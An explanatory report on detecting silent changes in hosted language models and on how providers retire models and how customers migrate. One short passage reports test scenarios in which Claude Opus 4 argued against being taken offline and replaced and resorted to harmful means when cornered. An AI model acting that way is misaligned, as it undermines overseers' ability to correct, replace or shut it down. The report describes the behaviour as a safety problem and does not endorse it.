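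A test for changes in a hosted model can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more changes, and the only way to reduce both is to collect more data. A test also can't prove that a model is unchanged, because a difference may show up only with prompts that nobody tried.

### Log probability tracking

Checking log probabilities is a cheaper way to detect a change in a model than collecting whole answers. Before a model picks a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These contain much more information than the chosen token. If a token's probability falls from 37% to 25%, its log probability falls from about −1.0 to −1.4, which is visible in a single response, whereas someone who sees only the chosen tokens needs many answers to notice.

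Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this. It sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token in return, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. The test therefore repeats the request several times in each of two periods, averages each token's log probabilities within each period, and measures how far apart the averages are:

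S = average over all tokens of | mean log probability in period 1 − mean log probability in period 2 |

If a token is missing from one of the lists, the method gives it the lowest value on that list.

The next step is to test whether S is larger than random variation would produce. Suppose one token's log probability was −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1 in three requests on Monday, and −1.3, −1.4 and −1.5 in three requests on Friday. The means are −1.0 and −1.4, so S is 0.4. If the model hadn't changed, shuffling the readings between the days would often produce a difference just as large. There are 20 ways to divide six readings into two groups of three. Only the real division and the same division with the days swapped give a difference of 0.4, so the p-value (the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the real one) is 2 in 20, or 10%. This is weak evidence of a change. With ten readings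 a day, a complete separation between the days would be much stronger evidence, because only two of the 184,756 possible divisions would produce it. In practice, the method tries a random sample of the divisions.

One token is usually enough to detect a change because training has side effects. Even an update aimed at invoices will generally shift the probabilities of the tokens that follow "x".

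### How small a change the method can find

Chauvin and colleagues created a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how sensitive such tests are. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each, by training them further, setting some of their weights to zero or adding random noise. The smallest alteration by training was one adjustment of the weights after one example conversation. A detection method's score is the probability that it rates an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered copy, so guessing would score 50%.

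| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 67.0% | $146 |

The costs assume OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The margins of error of the first two scores overlap, so the algebra questions may be nearly as good as log probability tracking over the whole benchmark. Log probability tracking is clearly better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions did so only when one in 16 was removed, and the longer answers only when half were. It could also detect a single training step, though less reliably when the training went into an adapter. In one of the models, a single adapter step moved the weights only about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary training step.

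The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint (one model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also obstruct the method by setting a minimum output length. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

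The researchers then monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Checking this often calls for a strict threshold, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year on each endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum, so they probably missed smaller changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead adds up evidence from successive checks with a statistic designed for continuous monitoring, so the tester can stop at any point.

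Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the original weights are public. They found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints monitored for a combined 6.9 years. If OpenAI's fingerprint labels were already changing as often in 2025 as they did in spring 2026, most of those label changes can't have affected the answers much.

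### Detecting changes from output alone

Most endpoints return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a method that relies on "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are equally probable.

A model gives each token a score, and the sampling temperature T determines how strongly the scores affect the choice. The odds of one token against another are:

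odds = e^(difference in scores ÷ T)

Suppose two tokens have the same score, so each appears half the time, and an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises to just 51%, and it would take thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, its odds become e^5, or about 148 to 1, so the other token almost never appears. With an ordinary prompt, one token is well ahead, so at low temperature the model would choose it both before and after the update. The researchers proved that as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to small changes vanishes unless there is a tie, in which case it grows without limit for nearly all changes.

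Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the scores, and small fluctuations between requests can change the outcome of a near-tie. To find border inputs, the method sends many random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that don't always get the same answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts. For each later check, it collects three answers per prompt and looks for a change in the mix of answers.

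On an extended version of TinyChange, this method scored 90% at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best earlier output-only method scored 88% at a cost of $67. Log probability tracking remains cheaper and slightly more accurate where it is available. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of the 131 live endpoints they tried, but they left out the more expensive models, so the share may differ for the most capable ones. The method fails if a provider hides a model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

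Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but it doesn't show that changes have become more frequent, because the earlier study used different endpoints and counting rules. One of the eight matched a public notice. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights.

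### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

These monitoring methods work best when a change affects every request and lasts. In August and September 2025, three serving bugs degraded Claude on some requests, although Anthropic had not released a new model under the old names. The company took weeks to find the bugs, according to its own account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

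The first bug appeared on August 5. It sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. If every request had been equally likely to be misrouted, a monitor that sent 24 requests would have had an 82% chance of missing the fault. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups would probably go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service hardly noticed, since the share there never exceeded 0.18%.

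The second bug began on August 25 with a faulty setting on some of Anthropic's servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code. The third bug came from the step that selects the most probable tokens. The software used an approximate method to save time, and a fault in a compiler (the program that translates code for the chips) sometimes made it drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had masked this fault until August 26, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

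Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's change in traffic.

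Anthropic undid the faulty changes in September and switched to an exact method for selecting tokens. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. The software developer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought this response relied too much on evaluations. He was surprised that Anthropic seemed to have no unit tests (automatic checks of individual components) for this code.

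### Intent and harm

Outside monitoring can detect a change but can't show whether the provider planned it. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with altered system prompts on the social network X on three occasions. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A monitor could have detected all three changes but couldn't have distinguished their causes. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic states that it never intentionally degrades its models because of demand. The postmortem supports this with a detailed technical account, but customers couldn't have confirmed it from Claude's answers.

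A few samples may not be enough to show whether a model has changed. Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the same database function on two consecutive days. The first day's code passed all their tests, and the second day's failed one. They suspected an unannounced change in the infrastructure, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and acknowledge that normal randomness can also cause such differences between runs.

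A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize a monitor's requests and answer them as before. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that outside tests can detect unintended changes but can't prove which system is running if the provider is determined to deceive. Stronger proof would need the provider's cooperation, for instance in using special hardware that signs each answer together with a record of the software that produced it. Contracts can also hinder outside testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking outright or ban competing uses in terms broad enough to cover it.

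The size of a statistical change is also a poor guide to the harm it does. One of the changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues flagged altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text. It may not have affected anyone. By contrast, a few backquote marks stopped most of GPT-4's otherwise working programs from running. A monitor can also test the wrong product. The changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 didn't affect the plain API, so a test of the API would have missed them.

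Customers can measure harm only with cases from their own work. The bookkeeper could keep 50 old invoices with known totals and run them every morning through her whole program, including the part that extracts the number. This test would miss rare faults, such as one that affects 0.8% of requests, but it would reveal the missing sentence on the first day, because all 50 totals would come back as zero.

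## Retirement rules and notice periods at the main providers

Providers announce retirements, so customers don't need a statistical test to notice them. But providers differ in how much notice they give, how closely they follow their own rules, and whether requests to a retired model fail or go to a different model.

### The published rules

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for image generators and specialized variants, such as versions for chat or coding. Preview models, which are released for early trials, can be retired with much less notice, and OpenAI gives two weeks as an example. It can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance requires it. It sets no minimum for such cases, so its rules would allow it to withdraw a model immediately if it found a dangerous flaw in the model's values.

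Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for every publicly released model and lists no exception for safety. It also gives each active model a tentative earliest retirement date, which is November 9, 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. A customer who started using this model in early December 2026 could therefore plan about eleven months ahead, longer than OpenAI's six months. Customers have less assurance with older models. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on October 15, 2026, so Anthropic could announce its retirement at any time and switch it off 60 days later.

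Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and other developers on its Azure cloud. Under its rules as of May 2026, it sets a model's retirement date at launch, normally 18 months ahead, and does not extend it. It stops accepting new customers for the model after 12 months and sends existing customers a reminder at least 60 days before retirement. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one by the time customers must switch. Customers therefore know the deadline from the start but have only three or four months to test the replacement. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model early over security or compliance problems.

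Google sells its Gemini models through two services with separate rules. On Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, a stable model has no fixed retirement date at first. As of May 2026, Google Cloud announced the date once the next stable version was out and blocked new access one month before retirement. The Gemini API, which also serves individual developers and smaller companies, includes aliases ending in "latest". Google emails users two weeks before it changes the model behind such an alias, but only for breaking changes, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation. Google added that limit in July 2026. A change in how the model words its answers would probably not count as a breaking change.

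| Service | Notice of retirement | Planned lifetime | After the retirement date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | At least 6 months; 3 for specialized variants and image models; about 2 weeks for some previews | Not specified | Requests fail |
| Anthropic API | At least 60 days | Tentative "not sooner than" date | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Azure | Date set at launch; reminder at least 60 days before (30 for previews) | Normally 18 months | Most standard deployments switch to a replacement unless the customer opts out |
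| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version appears | "Not before" dates for some models | Requests fail |
| Gemini API | From none to 103 days in 2026 announcements | As short as 8 weeks in practice | Requests fail or go to another model |

### Failing or rerouting

When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, and using an alias does not prevent this. When Anthropic retired claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 on November 30, 2026, the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 also stopped working instead of switching to a newer model.

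Microsoft lets customers with a standard deployment (a model set up for that customer's use) choose whether to have it upgraded as soon as a new default version appears, only at retirement, or never. A deployment that never upgrades stops working at retirement. Customers who have reserved computing capacity always have to migrate themselves. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1. It had not offered GPT-5.1 in standard deployments in any region before then, so customers who wanted to test the replacement beforehand had to set up a different type of deployment.

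Since December 1, 2026, Google has sent Gemini API requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged the newer model's prices, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. The two models don't accept all the same requests. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash has a different setting for the amount of reasoning and no longer lets a program write the opening words of the model's answer. Some programs will therefore stop with an error, while others will keep running on answers from a model their developers may never have tested.

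Rerouting suits a company that would rather have its website's chatbot give slightly different answers than none. The bookkeeper would be better off with an error message than a ledger full of zeros. Microsoft's settings accommodate both customers, but they have to know the settings exist.

New models can also lack controls that customers relied on. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature other than the default, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* state that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values. Developers who set a low temperature to get steadier answers lose that option when they migrate. The change also rules out monitoring these models with border inputs, which requires a temperature close to zero.

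### A dated name that changed its model

A date in a model's name normally marks a snapshot, but Google broke with this convention in spring 2025. On April 4, it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. On May 6, it released a newer preview that was better at writing code and announced that the March name would point to it. On June 26, it redirected both names to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who kept using the March name therefore received answers from three different models in less than three months.

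Developers should expect previews to be short-lived, but here they had no reason to retest their programs because the March model name kept working and still carried its old date. Anyone who compared results from April and late May under that name would have unknowingly compared two models.

Google has since rerouted requests for finished models as well. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, Google deprecated it and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, announcing both steps in the same changelog entry. Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, will last nine weeks. On December 1, Google gave two weeks' notice that requests for Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15. The two models cost the same per token and accept the same requests, but according to Releasebot's copy of the notice, Carbon can use more tokens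 on reasoning, which raises both the bill and the waiting time.

### Promises compared with practice

Anthropic has given at least 60 days' notice in all eleven of its deprecation announcements, but the notice periods have become shorter. Claude Opus 3 had 189 days between announcement and retirement. In the six announcements from December 2025 to November 2026, Anthropic gave between 60 and 62 days, so customers should not count on much more than the minimum.

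OpenAI mostly meets its minimum notice periods and sometimes exceeds them. It is giving six months' notice for the coding model gpt-5.3-codex, a specialized variant for which the minimum is three. But on October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on January 14, 2027, three months later. Customers who had planned around the six-month minimum lost half the time they expected. OpenAI's deprecations page lists these dates alongside that minimum and doesn't explain the difference. None of the four models resembles the page's examples of specialized variants, which are versions for chat, coding and research. OpenAI may have relied on its exception for safety or compliance, but the page doesn't mention it in connection with these models. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had given the full six months' notice for GPT-5.1, so it hadn't shortened the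 notice period for all its models.

Microsoft no longer gives most of OpenAI's newer models 18 months before retirement. In the June 2026 version of its retirement schedule, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have the full 18 months, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have only about 12. Microsoft's policy allows shorter lifetimes where a model's developer sets them. Customers still know the date from the start, so a shorter lifetime disrupts their plans less than a late announcement would.

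Google's shutdown dates have moved both earlier and later. Gemini 2.5 Flash was originally due to shut down on October 16, 2026. In an undated thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, developers reported that requests had begun to fail before then, with a message that the model was no longer available. One described a massive production outage. The model soon worked again, and one developer suspected that Google had disabled the wrong model. Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google removed the shutdown date from its documentation on August 3. On September 18, Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, but said they were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. It gave that notice on November 2 and began rerouting requests 29 days later.

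The model thus stayed available for six weeks past its original retirement date, which helped customers who had not yet migrated. Customers who had believed the October date rushed unnecessarily, and those who relied on the September statement had less than a month to migrate. Google Cloud also postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from October 2, 2026 to March 15, 2027, but announced this only 18 days before the original date. Late extensions reward customers who wait, and may lead them to take the next date less seriously.

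### The same model on different hosts

A model's retirement date depends on who hosts it. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, while Microsoft's June schedule keeps it on Azure until February 6, 2027. GPT-4o is due to retire first on Azure, on October 1, 2026, and then at OpenAI on January 14, 2027. Amazon sets its own schedule for Claude models on Bedrock, its service for hosted models, so Anthropic's dates don't apply there. Dates can also differ between Google's two services. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user found that Google Cloud listed October 20, 2026 for that model while the Gemini API listed no date.

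Customers could gain eight more weeks of GPT-5 by moving to Azure, but only if they had already deployed the model there. Under Microsoft's general rule, Azure closes a model to new customers a year after its launch, and for GPT-5 that date was August 2026.

A customer may also be unable to use the recommended replacement. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app wrote that its data had to stay in Canada. The replacements Google recommended seemed to run only in the United States, in the European Union or on a global service with no fixed location. A longer notice period would help this developer only if Google added a Canadian location in the meantime.

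### Fine-tuned models and test tools

OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same day as their base model, so customers with versions built on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 will lose them on January 14, 2027.

Until now, these customers could have repeated their training on a newer base model. OpenAI is ending that option in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start a new job through the self-serve platform. Existing fine-tuned models will run until their base models retire. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 therefore has until January 6 to train a successor. When the successor's base model retires, the company will have to describe the behavior it wants in a prompt or use its training examples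 with another provider.

Google ended fine-tuning on the Gemini API in May 2025, when it shut down the last model that supported it, though Google Cloud still offers the service. Microsoft keeps fine-tuned models running after their base model retires. Under its June schedule, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o can run until October 1, 2027, a year longer than the base model on Azure and more than eight months longer than fine-tuned versions at OpenAI.

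OpenAI is also withdrawing a tool that customers could have used to prepare for a migration. Its Evals product let them store test cases and score a model's answers, so it suited regression tests, which are fixed sets of cases that a customer reruns after each change to find what has become worse. By mid-November 2026 OpenAI had made Evals read-only, and it set the shutdown for November 30, after nearly six months' notice. It recommends a separate tool called Promptfoo, and on the same page advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before switching. Customers with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 in their products now have to move their tests to a new tool in the same months that they need those tests to choose a replacement model.

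### Models in ChatGPT

The minimum notice periods on OpenAI's deprecations page apply to the API. For ChatGPT, OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it generally retires models two generations back, and it set December 23 as the retirement date for GPT-5.6. Under this rule, a model's lifetime depends on how fast the company releases new ones. A model would last about a year if a new generation came every six months, but only about six months if one came every three. Users can't predict a model's retirement date because they don't know when the next generation will appear.

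Retirement from ChatGPT doesn't necessarily end access through the API. OpenAI's list of upcoming API shutdowns in mid-November did not include GPT-5.6. Users could therefore keep talking to the model through other software, but they would pay for each request and lose the system prompt and features that ChatGPT adds. Few people who use the app for advice or company are likely to try this.

### Why providers retire models

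Providers say they retire old models mainly because of the cost of keeping them running. *Anthropic's Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* states that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. One likely reason is that a model's weights have to stay loaded on expensive chips even when hardly anyone is using it. If one running copy of a model took 16 chips, keeping 20 old models available would take 320 chips, even with no requests. Google gave a similar reason when it restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026, saying this would leave enough capacity for both old and new work.

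OpenAI and Anthropic also describe the replacements as safer. Safety can justify withdrawing a particular model, but it probably doesn't explain most retirements. OpenAI sometimes sells customers reserved computers so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date, which it would be unlikely to do if it considered the model dangerous. When a provider retires a model to save money, customers can reasonably ask why it didn't wait or charge more for continued access, but when it is removing a serious flaw, each extra month of access also prolongs the harm the flaw does.

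Retiring a model can also create a safety problem. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to harmful ones when the scenario left it no other options. Anthropic sees this partly as a problem to address in training and partly as a reason to make retirement less final.

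### What remains after retirement

OpenAI's dedicated capacity comes closest to preserving a service as customers knew it, but OpenAI offers it only in some cases and through its sales team. It may suit a large company whose product depends on one model, but a bookkeeper with one small program is unlikely to find it worth the cost. Microsoft refuses all requests to extend a retirement date. Google Cloud offers Extended Lifecycle Access, which the developer of the Canadian wellness app expected Gemini 2.5 Flash to enter in October 2026.

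Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses widely internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use and records any preferences it expresses, without committing to act on them. In a trial of this procedure, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. In response, Anthropic published a support page for users moving between models.

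Because Anthropic preserves the weights, it could bring a retired model back. Its researchers could also compare the model with its successors, for instance to count negative flips that nobody measured at the time. But users have no access to the preserved models, and although Anthropic hopes to make them available again at some point, it hasn't set a date. A model's possible return years later doesn't help a customer whose program stops working when the model is retired.

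Even a restored model might not behave exactly as its users remember, because the promise covers only the weights, not the layers around them. The promise also doesn't mention customers' fine-tuned versions.

Anthropic has gone further for only one model, Claude Opus 3. The company retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of claude.ai and to API customers who apply. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic promises to grant these requests liberally. It also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, after the model expressed a wish to keep sharing its thoughts. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers loved its character. It makes no similar commitment for other models.

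Continued access on these terms lets people keep using a model they value, while new customers get newer models by default. It also leaves people exposed to the old model's faults. That may be acceptable for Opus 3, which Anthropic considered its best-aligned model when it was released in March 2024, but it would be much harder to defend for a model that users love because it flatters them.

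## What happens to applications when a model is withdrawn

With few exceptions, such as Claude Opus 3, customers lose access to a retired model and have to move their programs to another one. Programmers who do this publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, leave a record, because each saved change (a "commit") has a date and usually a short explanation. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) used these records to find out how many developers moved before the shutdown date and what happened to the others.

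### Late migrations on GitHub

Kim searched for commit messages that combined a retired model's name with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects between 2024 and 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to retirements that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had announced, and 3,933 of these concerned models that had already been shut down. Two graduate researchers read 300 of the matched commits and found that 62% were real migrations away from a retired model. The others updated a list or a manual, moved a program onto the retired model, or just mentioned it.

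These false matches were more common before the shutdown date than after it, so a simple count understates the share of migrations that came after shutdown. The simple count gives 72%, and correcting for the false matches raises the estimate to 82%, with a margin of error from 79% to 84%.

The median migration came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement. Of the migrations that came after shutdown, 9% came within a week, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. In the 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, the share of late migrations stayed at 73% after the first retirement, although the median delay fell from 45 days to 22.

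A late migration doesn't always mean a broken application, though Kim's abstract treats the two as the same. In the hand-coded sample, 40% of the real migrations that came after shutdown repaired a running product, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% tidied up lists of models. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and cleaned up the code later, and some applications may have had no users at the time. Some commit messages may also have left out the fault. If the 40% holds for all late migrations, which were 82% of the total, repairs made up about a third of all migrations. That is a lot of breakage for events with a published date, but far less than the share of migrations that were late.

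The figures also cover only public code whose authors named the retired model in a commit message. They omit projects that ended when their model was withdrawn, since those never migrated, and most companies' code, which is private.

### Does longer notice help?

Anthropic had the shortest notice periods, and its customers migrated latest. Kim estimates that 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models came after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down its Assistants API, an interface for building assistants, on August 26, 2026, and only about 13% of those migrations were late. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week. After the Assistants API closed, they made about twice the normal number.

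Using a statistical model, Kim found that notices 2.7 times as long were associated with about three-quarters lower odds of a late migration, meaning one that comes after shutdown. For example, if 90% of migrations were late with the shorter notice, the odds would be 9 to 1. Lowering those odds by three-quarters gives 2.25 to 1, so 69% of migrations would be late with the longer notice.

Several factors other than notice could explain part of this association. The commits come from only 13 retirements with known notice periods, and nearly all the short notices were Anthropic's, so the effect of notice is hard to separate from other differences between providers and their customers. When Kim compared whole retirements instead of single commits, chance alone would have produced a link at least as strong about 6% of the time. There are also clear exceptions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where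 98% of migrations were late despite 114 days' notice from Anthropic, and gpt-4-vision-preview, where 97% were late despite 183 days' notice from OpenAI. Kim points out that the Assistants API is an unusual case because leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may have led developers to start early.

The counting rule exaggerates the contrast too. Kim counted commits from no earlier than 30 days before the announcement until 180 days after shutdown. With 60 days' notice, that window covers 90 days before shutdown and 180 days after it. If developers ignored the deadline and migrated at a steady rate, 67% would be late. For the Assistants API, Kim counted a full year before shutdown but had only about a month of data after it, so the same steady rate would make 8% late. The observed late rate of 13% is therefore weak evidence that a year's notice made developers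 plan ahead.

However, the rule doesn't explain Anthropic's figures. Claude Opus 4.1 retired on August 5, 2026, and 84% of migrations came after that date, even though late migrations had only weeks to accumulate. If developers had migrated at a steady rate, about 35% of migrations would have come after retirement. Many developers evidently moved because the model had stopped working.

Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, which created something closer to an experiment. Developers made 23 to 29 migration commits a week from February through July, with no rush around either date. Perhaps developers don't act on a deadline that moves. Kim also couldn't rule out that Google switched the model off gradually, or that few of the programs were in active use, either of which could explain the steady pace.

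### How applications break

Requests to a withdrawn model usually fail. Anthropic's API, for example, returns error 404, "not found". One developer reported that "every outreach draft 404'd after discovery succeeded": the program still found people to contact but could no longer draft messages to them. In the hand-coded sample, 63% of late migrations from Anthropic's models included a mention of breakage, compared with 29% for Google's and 19% for OpenAI's.

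Some programs hide the error because programmers often write code that catches a failed request and shows the user something else, such as an apology or a demonstration version. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Another developer found that an analysis feature had been failing unnoticed for weeks after Gemini 2.0 Flash shut down. The coders found such silent failures in 14 of 180 real migrations, or 8%. If the bookkeeper had told her program to record zero whenever a request failed, the model's retirement would fill her ledger with zeros, just as the update did.

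Changing the model's name doesn't always restore service, because the new model may reject settings that the old one accepted. Kim found changes to settings in 7.5% of commit messages. On October 21, 2026, Anthropic released a version of its API that rejects temperature and two related sampling settings for every model, not just newer ones. New editions of its client libraries, which developers use to send requests, use this version by default, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A program that still sets a temperature can therefore start failing after a library update, even if its model stays the same.

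Customers who lost Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026 had more to change. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists five kinds of setting that cause errors in the recommended replacement. They include the sampling settings, fixed reasoning budgets, the old way of switching reasoning off, and supplying the opening words of the model's answer. Developers also can no longer force the model to use a particular tool. If a program relied on this to store every invoice total in a database, its developer now has to put that instruction in the prompt, and the model may answer without storing anything.

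Other differences cause no error. The same text uses about 30% more tokens in Sonnet 5.5 than in Sonnet 4.5, which affects costs and length limits. The longer notes the model writes between tool calls now arrive empty by default, so an application that displayed them as progress reports stops showing them.

Pinned snapshots, whose end dates developers may forget, were a less common cause of breakage. Both coders identified this cause in 6 of 118 real migrations, which Kim treats as a minimum because the coders often disagreed on this question. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether moving from the dated snapshot of gpt-5-mini to the plain name would be a safe migration. OpenAI's schedule lists the same shutdown date, December 11, 2026, for both, so it would not be. OpenAI's announcements haven't always been this clear. In another thread, *Deprecation notice*,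 users complained that a list of shutdowns named the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it.

### How much work a migration takes

Most migrations in Kim's data were small, but some kinds of application needed far more new code than others:

| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) | After shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
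| Agents that use tools | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Answers drawn from retrieved documents | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned models | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The shares in the last column are not corrected for false matches. Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the customer's training is lost with the base model. But the figure of 693 lines is based on only 62 migrations, and in the hand-checked migrations the medians for the three heavier types were between 224 and 411 lines. Line counts also exclude the time spent on retraining and testing.

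Some of that retraining can be avoided, but only if the customer has access to the model's internals. *Don't Start Over* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied recommendation systems that store each user's tastes as a learned list of numbers and feed it into the model with each request. A new model can't interpret the old lists, so the researchers trained a small converter on 2,000 users. This took about half an hour, compared with 24 hours to retrain every user's list. They used small open-weight models. Hosted services generally accept only ordinary input such as text and images, not these lists.

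In 94% of the migrations, developers had to edit the code because they had written the model's name there instead of in a settings file. In 26%, they had to change the name in three or more files.

Few customers leave a provider that retires their model. Among the 2,236 migrations with a named destination, 8% went to a different provider, and another 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Customers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave. Kim concludes that longer notice would lose providers few customers and would save customers weeks of outage. But keeping a model running longer costs money, and a provider has little commercial reason to spend it if customers stay anyway.

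### Replacing Claude 3 Haiku at Verint

The software company Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The system mainly helps call center staff answer customers' questions from a set of documents. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint chose a successor. Verint has to choose a new model for each of its products about once a year because the old ones are retired.

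Verint began with eleven models that had passed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. It then dropped any that couldn't reliably produce output in XML, a structured format, with a flag for questions the documents don't answer. This eliminated both of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples of correct output to the prompt solved it. Verint compared the remaining models with Claude 3 Haiku on correct answers, refusals and speed, and checked for unwanted phrases such as "according to my sources". Finally, it looked for a combination of models that covered all its regions.

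Grading thousands of answers by hand would have taken too long, so Verint used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, as an automatic judge. To find out how far they could trust it, three people graded a sample of answers themselves. On Verint's own test questions, the judge passed 37 of 40 correct answers but also 5 of 14 wrong ones. Adjusted for the small sample, this gives pass rates of 90.5% for correct answers and 37.5% for wrong ones. If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong before the judge sees it, then:

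chance that a passed answer is correct = 0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.375) = 71%

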